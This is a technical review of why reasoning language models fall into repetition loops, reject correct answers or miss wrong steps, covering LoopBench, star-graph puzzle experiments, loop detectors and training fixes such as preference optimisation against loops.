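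The numerical rates may include some correct answers. One sample item asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, and a model that writes one digit per token would exceed the 500-token threshold with a correct answer. This item contradicts Duan and colleagues' justification for the threshold, which is that no item needs more than 500 digits. It is unclear how many other items have the same problem.

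The same study found far fewer loops on ordinary benchmarks. At a temperature of 0.1, the 7B distilled Qwen model looped on 16.7% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with the 49% that Pipis and colleagues measured with greedy decoding on two years of problems. The slightly higher temperature and the different rules for counting loops may explain part of the gap. Duan and colleagues also applied a mild repetition penalty to all open models. Their AIME rates are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests they sampled one response per problem, so a rate of 3.3% would mean one loop.

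Raising the temperature reduced looping in most models on LoopBench, but not all. The total loop rate for the 7B distilled Qwen model fell from 92.1% at a temperature of 0.1 to 18.7% at 1.0. For Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9% over the same range, while statement loops fell.

Closed models looped less. Duan and colleagues tested several models through their developers' online services at default settings, with thinking on and off. For DeepSeek, they compared two separate services, DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat.

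| Model | Numerical, thinking on | Numerical, thinking off | Statement, thinking on | Statement, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek | 11.0% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

All three models had slightly more statement loops with thinking on, but for Gemini and Claude the difference was two responses out of 700. Those two models had fewer numerical loops with thinking on, while DeepSeek had more. These rates may be too low, because developers of closed models often return only a summary of the trace, which could hide a loop.

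Duan and colleagues write that most closed models other than Gemini and Claude had numerical loop rates above 15%, but in their table only four of the eight results for those models are above 15%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 with thinking on is at exactly 15%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus with thinking on and both DeepSeek services are below it.

### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation with size, but their LoopBench results only partly support this. Among the distilled Qwen models, the total loop rate falls from 62% at 7B to 56% at 14B and 50% at 32B. It also falls with size at the other two temperatures.

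The total loop rate is nearly flat across the Qwen3 models because two opposite trends cancel out. Between 8B and 32B, statement loops fall from 10.4% to 4.3%, while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%. Both trends also appear at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Larger models may really be more prone to numerical loops, or they may complete more of the long expansions that the rule mistakes for loops. Checking whether the flagged answers are correct would help to decide between these explanations.

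Larger size therefore seems to reduce verbatim repetition of sentences within a model family, but training can matter more than size between families. On LoopBench, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later distilled model, looped in 15.4% of responses, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B and less than a third of the rate of the 32B distilled Qwen model. Similarly, in the AIME results of Pipis and colleagues, the 32B distilled Qwen model looped more than OpenThinker3-1.5B under their main rule.

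A very small model can also have a low loop rate. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, published in January 2026, reports that the loop rate of a 1.2-billion-parameter model fell from 15.0% after SFT to 0.36% after RL with verifiable rewards, by which point the company had trained specifically against loops. The company measured these rates itself, on its own prompts.

### Newer models and deployed products

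Some open models released in 2026 still loop. In July, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reported a loop rate of 22.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding, on prompts that require heavy reasoning. An early version of Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B looped in 10.2% of responses. The company counts four repeats as a loop. It was presenting a remedy, so it had reason to choose prompts that provoke loops. Comparable rates for the leading closed models of 2026 do not seem to be public.

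How often a model loops also depends on the kind of text a user asks for. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) compares prose with structured output at default settings. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose responses and 21% of its structured ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, an older model without reasoning training, the rates were 7% and 16%. A benchmark of mathematics problems may therefore understate how often a model loops when it writes lists or data files.

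The best-documented case in a deployed product involves Google's Gemini. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* describes user reports from June to early August 2025 in which the chatbot repeated statements such as "I am a failure" while working on a task. In a coding session described by PC Gamer, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and multiple universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

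If those repeats were consecutive, the 30-gram rule would catch them, because the same run of 30 words would occur 79 times. The rule would miss the list before them, because every item named something new. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* reported that Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" on August 7, 2025, and said the company was working on a fix. He treated the self-criticism as repeated text, and the loop is not evidence of distress.

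Loops can also cost users money. In *Gemini 2.5 Model Bug Causing Massive Bills*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeated an HTML line-break tag until it reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and that Google had charged for the output. This is one user's unconfirmed account.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the looping bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already released updates to address it, according to Windows Central. Google did not publish the supporting data. Duan and colleagues saw no loops from Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on across 230 questions from ordinary benchmarks, which is compatible with Google's figure. With that sample size, the true rate on such questions could still be as high as about 1.3%.

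## Why a model enters a loop and cannot leave it

Language models repeated themselves long before they wrote thinking traces. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues showed that models produce generic, repetitive text when the decoding method strongly favours probable tokens. Other researchers then tried new training objectives and decoding rules, and found that models repeat more when their training text repeats more. Pipis and colleagues recount that the problem eased as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models. Reasoning traces contain a lot of restating, checking and starting again, so a model trained on them learns many ways to return to an earlier point.

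### An easy step competes with a hard one

At many points in a trace, a model can either take the next step of the argument or go back over something it has already written. Pipis and colleagues argue that loops begin when the model has learned the second option better than the first.

Their Proposition 3.1 describes an extreme case. Suppose the training traces take an easy repeating step, such as restating a fact, with probability $p$, and the right next step with probability $1-p$. There are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step, and the student model cannot tell them apart. If $q_0$ is the probability that the student gives the easy step and $q_i$ the probability it gives the right step for situation $i$, its average training loss is

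$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when $q_0 = p$ and every other $q_i = (1-p)/n$. The easy step keeps its full probability, while the candidates for the right step split the remaining probability equally.

Suppose the training traces repeat the previous step with probability $p = 0.3$ and otherwise move forward to one of five equally likely candidates. Each candidate has probability 0.7/5 = 0.14, so repeating is the most probable single step, even though the traces moved forward 70% of the time. With three candidates, each has probability of about 0.23 and greedy decoding still repeats. With two, each has probability 0.35 and greedy decoding moves forward. After a repeat, the probabilities are nearly the same, so greedy decoding repeats again.

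Real models can usually tell situations apart to some degree, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained from scratch. They adapted a path-finding puzzle called a star graph from Bachmann and Nagarajan, in which several arms lead out from a central node, the root. The model receives a list of connections, a start node next to the root, and a goal at the end of one arm. It must write a walk to the goal. The training walks step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn because the prompt names the start node. Stepping forward is also easy, except at the root, where the model has to pick the right arm.

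A network of about 85 million parameters often went back and forth between the start and the root when the puzzle had five arms of four steps each. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.5% of puzzles, while picking an arm at random would succeed in 20%. When the arms had two steps, which makes the right arm easier to learn, the network solved nearly every puzzle and hardly ever looped.

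Shrinking the network brought the loops back on the short arms. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network never returned from the root to the start, while a two-layer network did so about 10 times per puzzle and a one-layer network about 53 times. This fits the observation that smaller models within a family loop more. But the two small networks also assigned the jump back a higher probability than it had in the training walks. Proposition 3.1 does not predict this, so confusion between arms explains only part of the looping.

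Pipis and colleagues later learned that a padding error had affected the first version of these experiments. They retrained the networks, which changed some figures but not the main conclusions.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem in which twelve letters are paired at random into two-letter words. It had to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace where the final loop began and let the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there with greedy decoding. The teacher did not loop in any of five attempts, while the student looped in all five.

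They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-5 to judge whether each contained a useful insight. It identified 34 such continuations from the teacher and 1 from the student. Both models were continuing the same text, so the difference must come from what each had learned. The test covered only one problem, and nobody has measured how many real loops begin this way.

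The explanation extends beyond distillation. Pipis and colleagues compare RL to training a model on the best of several of its own attempts, which would also leave a gap between the data and what the model can learn from it.

### The same mistake on every visit

A model can also loop when every option is easy to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk followed a random arm to its end and returned to the start if the arm was wrong. A network that learned this perfectly would give each of the five arms a probability of 20%. The trained network came close, but its small errors were correlated over time. In 80% of cases, the most likely arm on one visit to the start was also the most likely on the next.

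Greedy decoding turns such a slight preference into a fixed choice. Under greedy decoding, the network entered its most visited arm about 12 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in 44% of puzzles. It reached the goal in about 99% of puzzles at every positive temperature that Pipis and colleagues tested.

Copying its earlier choice from the text cannot explain all of the network's persistence. Its second-ranked arm also stayed the same between visits 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding does not choose that arm.

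Pipis and colleagues see a similar pattern in the trace where OpenThinker3-1.5B counts eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the digits in the other three even positions to add up to 18. That leaves 0 for the last digit, which the problem does not allow. The model called this a contradiction, went back to the divisibility rule and derived the same faulty condition.

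When Pipis and colleagues cut the trace at the first contradiction, the teacher model, QwQ-32B, corrected the equation in all five greedy continuations. The student model repeated the mistake two or three more times before correcting it. At a temperature of 0.7, the teacher escaped the loop in all 50 samples and the student in 19 of 50.

That gap is too large to come from a slight preference among equally good options, so the correction was probably also hard for the student to learn. Pipis and colleagues built a ten-armed puzzle that combines the two problems. The training walks choose the right arm with probability 0.5 and four wrong arms with probability 0.125 each. Suppose the student cannot tell which arm is right. Once it has tried a wrong arm, it can recognise only that arm, and the best estimate of that arm's probability is 0.125. The other nine arms share the remaining 0.875, or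 about 0.097 each, so the arm that has just failed is now the most probable choice.

The trained network looped heavily on this puzzle and reached the goal in 15% of cases with greedy decoding. This is a plausible mechanism for flaw repetition.

### What happens just before the text repeats

Duan and colleagues studied how loops begin in real models, mainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. They found that statement loops often begin at an impasse, where the model cannot reach a solution but does not stop.

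One example is a puzzle about twelve people who each tell the truth or lie. Qwen3-32B found two consistent solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It then wrote that such puzzles typically have a unique solution, so it must have made a mistake. It looked for the mistake, found none, wrote that it was at a loss and started the search again in the same words. Working through the twelve statements confirms that the puzzle has exactly those two solutions, so the model entered the loop by treating a correct result as a mistake.

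Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping samples with 50 others and found that the frequency of words such as "But" and "Wait", and the network's attention to them, peaked just before the text began to repeat. They conclude that this surge drives the loop. But they did not add or remove any of the words to test this, so the surge could equally be a symptom of the model being stuck.

They also found that meaning starts to repeat before wording does. They averaged the model's internal state over each sentence of a looping trace and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. The trace was already cycling through the same few clusters before any sentence recurred word for word. This finding is also observational and comes from individual example traces.

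Numerical loops start differently, mostly when a task requires a long, regular string of digits. For example, GPT-OSS-20B worked out 1 ÷ 193 step by step and correctly found that the digits repeat after 192 places. But when it wrote out the result, it repeated a much shorter block of digits without end.

### Why each repeat makes the next more likely

As a loop continues, the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a single token. Researchers measure this with entropy:

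$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Five equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2.3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Duan and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply towards zero when a loop began, and that the model's internal state at a recurring word became almost identical from one cycle to the next. Pipis and colleagues saw the same growth in certainty in both of the OpenThinker3-1.5B traces they examined.

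Duan and colleagues explain this through attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the network computes the next one. Most of the weight goes to the first tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once the recent text consists of copies of one passage, the network draws mainly on those copies and assigns a higher probability to another. The pattern fits the behaviour, but Duan and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention weights would end the loop.

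Two experiments by Pipis and colleagues come closer to a causal test. In the star-graph puzzle, they made one in every 1,000 training examples a walk that did nothing but loop. The trained network's probability of jumping back to the start then rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down. In one setting at a temperature of 0.2, the looping examples raised the average number of returns per puzzle from about 6 to 34. So in this small network, loops reinforced themselves only if the training data contained some repetition. Ordinary training text also contains passages that repeat many times, which could have the same effect on larger models.

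The other experiment used the final loop in the divisibility trace, where the student repeated a line of sums. Pipis and colleagues let the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from the point where the student was stuck. It had escaped the earlier contradiction every time, but here all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop, so the weaker model's text was apparently enough to trap a stronger one.

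*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses a stricter test, editing the network directly to see whether changing a single neuron can stop repetition. In two of its four models, those with 26 and 31 billion parameters, loops persisted after the edit on three prompts that tend to provoke them, so the neurons chosen for those models cannot have been the only cause.

The two research groups disagree about the underlying cause of looping. Duan and colleagues found no clear link between looping and distillation, and they blame the way models generate text rather than a lack of capacity. But their results don't rule out errors in learning. At a temperature of 0.6, QwQ-32B had statement loops in 5.8% of LoopBench responses, compared with 36.0% for the distilled Qwen model of the same size, so differences in training most likely explain the gap.

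### Higher temperature and repetition penalties

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, so that the model sometimes picks a less probable step and leaves the loop. This makes loops rarer but does not correct the wrong probabilities the model has learned. In a version of the star-graph puzzle whose training walks sometimes explored wrong arms, the network needed 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would need 25, and it reached the goal in 72% of puzzles. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer traces than their teacher at high temperature, even after most loops had disappeared.

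Temperature worked well where the errors were small. In the puzzle with five equally good arms, the network's walks at a temperature of 1 were about 30 steps long, as in its training data.

Raising the temperature is also better at preventing loops than at ending them. If the next token in a loop has a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6, a common setting for reasoning models, cuts the chance of sampling any other token from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,100. Duan and colleagues add that high temperatures can make reasoning less accurate, and some models loop often even then. GPT-OSS-20B looped in 62% of LoopBench responses at a temperature of 0.1 and in 25% at 1.0.

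A repetition penalty can discourage loops, but it also lowers the scores of numbers and symbols that a correct solution needs to reuse. Its effects can also be hard to interpret. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a penalty raised the number of the 26-billion-parameter model's responses with tight loops from 2 to 7 out of 8 on one prompt, yet many more of the responses ended on their own.

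### Predicting a loop from internal states

If a trace's reasoning starts to repeat before its wording does, software could detect the loop early. Duan and colleagues built a three-step early detector for statement loops using CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a shift in a series of measurements.

1. After each sentence $i$, the detector averages the model's last-layer internal state over the sentence. A probe turns this average, $h_i$, into a score $x_i = w^\top h_i + b$, which is positive when the sentence resembles text from a loop.
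2. The detector adds up how far the scores exceed a reference value $r$, the average score in traces without loops: $S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$. The sum cannot fall below zero.
3. It raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, between three and five depending on the model.

As an invented example, suppose $r$ is 0.2, the threshold is 2 and the required run is three sentences. Scores of 0.1, 1.0, 0.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 give sums of 0, 0.8, 0.6, 1.6, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.0. The sum passes 2 at the fifth sentence and stays above it, so the alarm goes off at the seventh. The high score in the second sentence is not enough to trigger the alarm by itself.

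Duan and colleagues tested the detector on LoopBench with greedy decoding. They also tried inserting an instruction to conclude and answer, either after a sentence had repeated three times or as soon as the detector raised an alarm. The last two columns of the table show how many of 50 looping traces per model then ended within 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Loops caught early | False alarms | Average warning, in tokens | Finished, late instruction | Finished, early instruction |
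|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 | 80% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 1,872 | 70% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 1,865 | 68% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 | 66% | 70% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 | 58% | 66% |
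| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 1,456 | 74% | 78% |

The warning comes early enough to be useful, but Duan and colleagues are too generous in calling the false alarm rate low. About half of their test traces looped, far more than in ordinary use. If 10% of traces looped, the detector for the 7B model would catch 74 of the 100 loops in every 1,000 traces and interrupt 216 normal traces, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

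With the early instruction, every model finished between one and four more traces out of 50. Duan and colleagues did not report whether the answers were right, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. They also describe the decoding in this experiment as greedy in one place and non-greedy in another, which matters because sampling alone can break some loops.

### Training loops away

The theory of correlated errors implies that changing the training data could reduce looping. Pipis and colleagues altered the star-graph walks by reducing an arm's probability by 0.1 once the walk had visited it. The network trained on these walks never entered the same arm twice under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle. The researchers suggest that developers could similarly choose traces in which the teacher model tries something new when it returns to an earlier decision, but they have not tested this on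 a full-sized reasoning model.

Developers have had more practical success by training models on their own loops. Liquid AI found that supervised fine-tuning did not fix looping in its 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to The Daily Pac's *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026), the company then sampled six responses to each prompt, used a language model to choose which to prefer and which to reject, and labelled those that looped. It also penalised repeated word sequences early in reinforcement learning.

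Training of this kind relies on pairs of outputs. *DeLoop* (2026) applies it to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions and can get stuck repeating one of them. It collects moments where a model repeated an action and pairs the repeated action $y^-$ with a better one $y^+$ in the same context. Let $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives an action $y$ in that context, $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and $r(y) = \log\left(p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)\right)$. The training loss for the pair is then

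$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the model makes the better action more likely and the repeated action less likely than the original model did. *DeLoop* trains Qwen3-8B on 8,000 such pairs from the model's own attempts.

Liquid AI's Antidoom method, published in July 2026, is narrower. According to gmagazine, it retrains only the token that starts a loop, spreading its probability over several sensible alternatives. This intervenes before the model's certainty has built up. Liquid AI collects about 20,000 pairs from the model's own looping outputs. In its own tests, the loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early LFM2.5-2.6B model and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding.

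The company reports no loss of accuracy, and benchmark scores rose for both models. It attributes the improvement in its own model entirely to reduced looping, since the training pairs teach nothing new about mathematics or code. That explanation is plausible, because a model that loops never gives an answer, but the figures come from the company that developed the method.

Other developers have adopted the same kind of training. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes using it between SFT and RL for all six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, so the developers did not rely on size alone to prevent loops, even in the largest model. They note that one looping response can stall an agent's whole task.

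Simply rewarding short traces can lower accuracy. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a four-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.8% with ordinary RL, but fell to 58.5% when correct answers earned a bonus for brevity. Their method gives full credit when a trace first reaches the right answer and less each time it confirms that answer. Adding it to a stronger form of RL raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The method targets overthinking in general, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from fewer loops.

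### Whether a loop is a failure of monitoring

Much of the evidence suggests that loops are a fault in text generation. The star-graph networks looped even though they were never trained to check their work, and base models produce numerical loops about as often as reasoning models do. The Phi-4 models often looped after they had found the answer, when there was nothing left to check.

Reasoning models carry information that could interrupt a loop. A simple probe on internal states distinguished statement loops from normal text with at least 98% accuracy in every model that Duan and colleagues tested. However, verbatim repetition is easy to recognise, and the probe does not show that the model itself uses the information. Qwen3-32B kept writing that it was at a loss, and most looping models finished their traces when given an outside instruction to conclude. In these cases the failure is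 one of control, because the models could stop but nothing in their own text led them to do so.

In some loops of meaning, monitoring itself fails. In the divisibility trace, the model detected a contradiction but did not find the equation that caused it. In the truth-teller puzzle, it judged a correct solution to be wrong. Both loops followed from a bad judgement about the work, and a model with better judgement might have avoided them.

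Liquid AI's results suggest that most verbatim loops can be removed without better monitoring. Its training removed 86% to 96% of the loops it counted, without teaching the models anything about checking answers. But the company counts only near-identical repeats, so its figures do not show whether the training also helps with traces like the one about divisibility by 22, in which the model repeated a mistake in different words.

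## Wrong steps that go unnoticed and right answers that are abandoned

A model that checks its own work can miss a wrong step, as in the multiplication example, where it repeats 48 × 7 = 326 without noticing the error. It can also reject a correct answer, as Qwen3-32B did with the truth-teller puzzle. A model that doubts itself more will catch more wrong steps, but it will also abandon more correct answers unless it gets better at telling correct steps and answers from wrong ones.

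### Recognising an unhelpful thought

To test whether models notice bad reasoning, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, prepared four kinds of reasoning they knew to be bad. They paired these with 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. One question describes a polynomial $p$ of degree 5 and asks for $p(8)$, which is 3/56.

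| Kind of thought | What it contains | Example for the polynomial question |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling without any content | Phrases about working step by step and having the answer |
| Irrelevant | A solution to an unrelated question | A discussion of photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A solution to a slightly different question | A calculation of $p(6)$ for a polynomial of degree 3 |
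| Incorrect | A faulty solution to the right question | A calculation that ends in $p(8)$ = 1/9 |

The incorrect thoughts came from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, which makes many mistakes. It produced usable incorrect thoughts for 1,240 of the questions.

In the recognition test, five distilled DeepSeek models, from 7B to 70B, were each given a question and a thought and judged whether the thought was good. Most of them reliably spotted uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, and accuracy rose with model size.

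All five models did badly on incorrect thoughts, and were much worse at judging an incorrect solution than at solving the same question from scratch. They also approved correct solutions far more often than they rejected incorrect ones, so they seem inclined to accept any solution that addresses the right question. When such a model checks a step and finds no error, that is weak evidence that the step is right.

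The 7B model's score partly reflects a failure to follow instructions. In 62% of its errors on incorrect thoughts, it tried to solve the question instead of judging the text.

### Recovering from one

Yang and colleagues then placed the same thoughts at the start of the model's own trace and let the model continue, so it could still notice the problem and start again. A model that always recovered would score as well as it does without the injected text.

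Without injected thoughts, every model's average accuracy was above 70%, and all four kinds of thought lowered it. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts did the most damage, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92% relative to the baseline. The large models had recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked about them, but they continued the same thoughts when these appeared in their own reasoning traces.

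The models seem to have an ability that they fail to use, although the recognition test made the task easier by specifying which fault to look for. For an irrelevant thought, the model only had to say whether the text solved the given question or a different one. A full-length thought also ends with an answer, so ending the trace is a natural next step. Models rarely start solving a different question by themselves, so the test shows more about how they treat foreign text than their own mistakes. Recognition and recovery were both poor for incorrect thoughts, the most realistic kind.

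Larger models did not recover better from short irrelevant thoughts. With only the first 10% of an irrelevant thought injected, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar trend. The difference shrank as the injected text grew longer and disappeared when the whole thought was injected.

To see why, Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only after the trace ended, and in five it succeeded by luck. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the style of the injected text.

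In 29 of the 30 failed traces, the model reconsidered its work at least once, but it rechecked a step within the wrong problem and never checked whether it was solving the right one. Larger models may be more easily distracted because they are better at continuing whatever text they are given. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the researchers read traces from only one size of model.

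Prompting models to look out for mistakes barely helped, changing accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the injected thought with "But wait, let me think again" worked better. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but accuracy with these two kinds still reached at most about half its normal level. For the other kinds, the gain was 2 to 13 points.

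Misleading text in the prompt does less damage. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added false background statements to 6,828 school science questions and tested two models with thinking on and off.

| Model | Thinking | No added text | Two misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | On | 96.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 86.4% | 74.9% |
| Hunyuan-7B | On | 83.1% | 62.5% |
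| Hunyuan-7B | Off | 70.1% | 63.6% |

Misleading statements lowered both models' accuracy more with thinking on, but their accuracy was also higher to begin with. Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the harm. However, with two misleading statements, Qwen3-8B still scored slightly higher with thinking than without, while Hunyuan-7B scored slightly lower. Thinking lost most of its advantage, so the models evidently did not use the extra text to check the statements.

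### Finding where a right answer turns wrong

An abandoned right answer is hard to see in a trace because models often don't state an answer until the end. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) look for one with a three-step prefix method that cuts the trace at successive points.

1. The model writes a full trace, and software splits it into steps at the line breaks.
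2. The software takes every prefix of the trace, from no steps at all to the full text. To each it adds a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the answer, followed by the opening of a final answer. The model has to fill in the rest.
3. A second model extracts each forced answer, and the software compares it with the correct one.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer after step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N$ be the last step. A trace shows harmful overthinking if some $z_i = 1$ but $z_N = 0$. The harmful overthinking rate $H$ is the share of all questions for which this happens:

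$$H = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_i z_i(x) = 1 \ \text{and}\ z_N(x) = 0\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions. Caldarella and colleagues use the term "verbose overthinking" for cases where the model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and still ends with that answer. This wastes computation but does no other harm.

They applied the method mainly to open models that reason about images. The table gives rates of harmful overthinking on four sets of image questions, including AI2D, which covers school science diagrams, and MathVista, which covers mathematics.

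| Model | AI2D | VMCBench | MMStar | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 9.2% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 14.2% |

Rates were higher on harder tests, reaching 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of competition problems with images. They were also high for two models working on text alone, at 22.1% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1 on GPQA's science questions. Qwen3's final answer was wrong on 44.2% of those questions, so in half of its failures it had produced the right answer at an earlier cut.

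Some of these right answers must be lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and the method forces an answer at every step. Five blind guesses would include the right option with a probability of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should inflate the rate most on multiple-choice questions, whereas they measured 11% on those and 24% on free-answer questions. This is reasonable, but the two groups contain different questions, and a difference in difficulty could produce the same result.

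AIME problems are a better test, because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a blind guess is almost never right. Both text models had a rate of 33.3% on AIME 2025. However, a forced answer can still repeat a number that was only a candidate in the trace. The samples also seem small. All the AIME percentages are multiples of 1/12 for Qwen3 and 1/18 for InternS1, so the results could come from as few as 12 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1.

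Once a trace had reached a right answer, the chance that the forced answer was still right fell to about 20% after 100 more steps. Traces that long come mostly from problems that are hard for the model, so this figure may not hold for easy ones.

The researchers compared the last correct prefix with the full trace in 4,842 cases and had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, classify the error. Misread images and faulty logic accounted for most errors. Calculation slips were not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one example, a model had to identify which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first answered krill, which was correct, but then switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

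### Taking a vote among intermediate answers

If right answers often turn up before the end of a trace, a vote among intermediate answers might recover some of them. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) tried this in *Beyond the Last Answer* with seven open models on AIME 2024 and 2025. They cut each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and let the model continue reasoning from each cut to an answer, whereas the prefix method forces an answer at the cut. They then took the most frequent answer.

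In most settings, the most frequent answer was right more often than the last answer of the original trace. The largest gain was 13.3 percentage points, for Light-R1-7B-DS on AIME 2024. Each exam has 30 problems, so this is a gain of four problems. Accuracy fell in two settings, by two problems for DeepScaleR-1.5B and one for QwQ-32B. These drops contradict the paper's remark that it found no case where the last answer was right and the most frequent one wrong.

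It is unclear how much of the gain comes from recovering abandoned answers. Hammoud and colleagues limited every call to 8,192 tokens, which is short for AIME, so some original traces may have been cut off before reaching an answer, while each continuation could use another 8,192. Voting also requires many extra runs, and the study did not compare it with a vote among the same number of independent traces. Still, the results show that a single trace's last answer often doesn't reflect what the model can work out from the same material.

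### Whether visible checking helps

Reasoning models check themselves in writing far more often than other models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to judge which behaviours each trace contained. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, compared with 3% to 15% for their non-reasoning counterparts. Expressions of doubt appeared in 25% to 85%, compared with 4% to 28%.

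On text questions, accuracy was 12.4 percentage points higher with self-correction than without it, 1.0 point higher with consideration of alternatives, and 13.9 points lower with expressions of doubt.

These are associations, and hard questions could cause both doubt and errors, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight traces per question from Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems. Among traces for the same question, those with self-correction were correct 27 percentage points more often, while doubt made almost no difference. A model that revises a step has usually found something to fix, but it may write that it is unsure without having found anything.

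The study measures self-correction with a recovery rate, the share of traces with at least one detected fault that end in a correct final answer.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | Visual puzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 16.8% | 6.3% |
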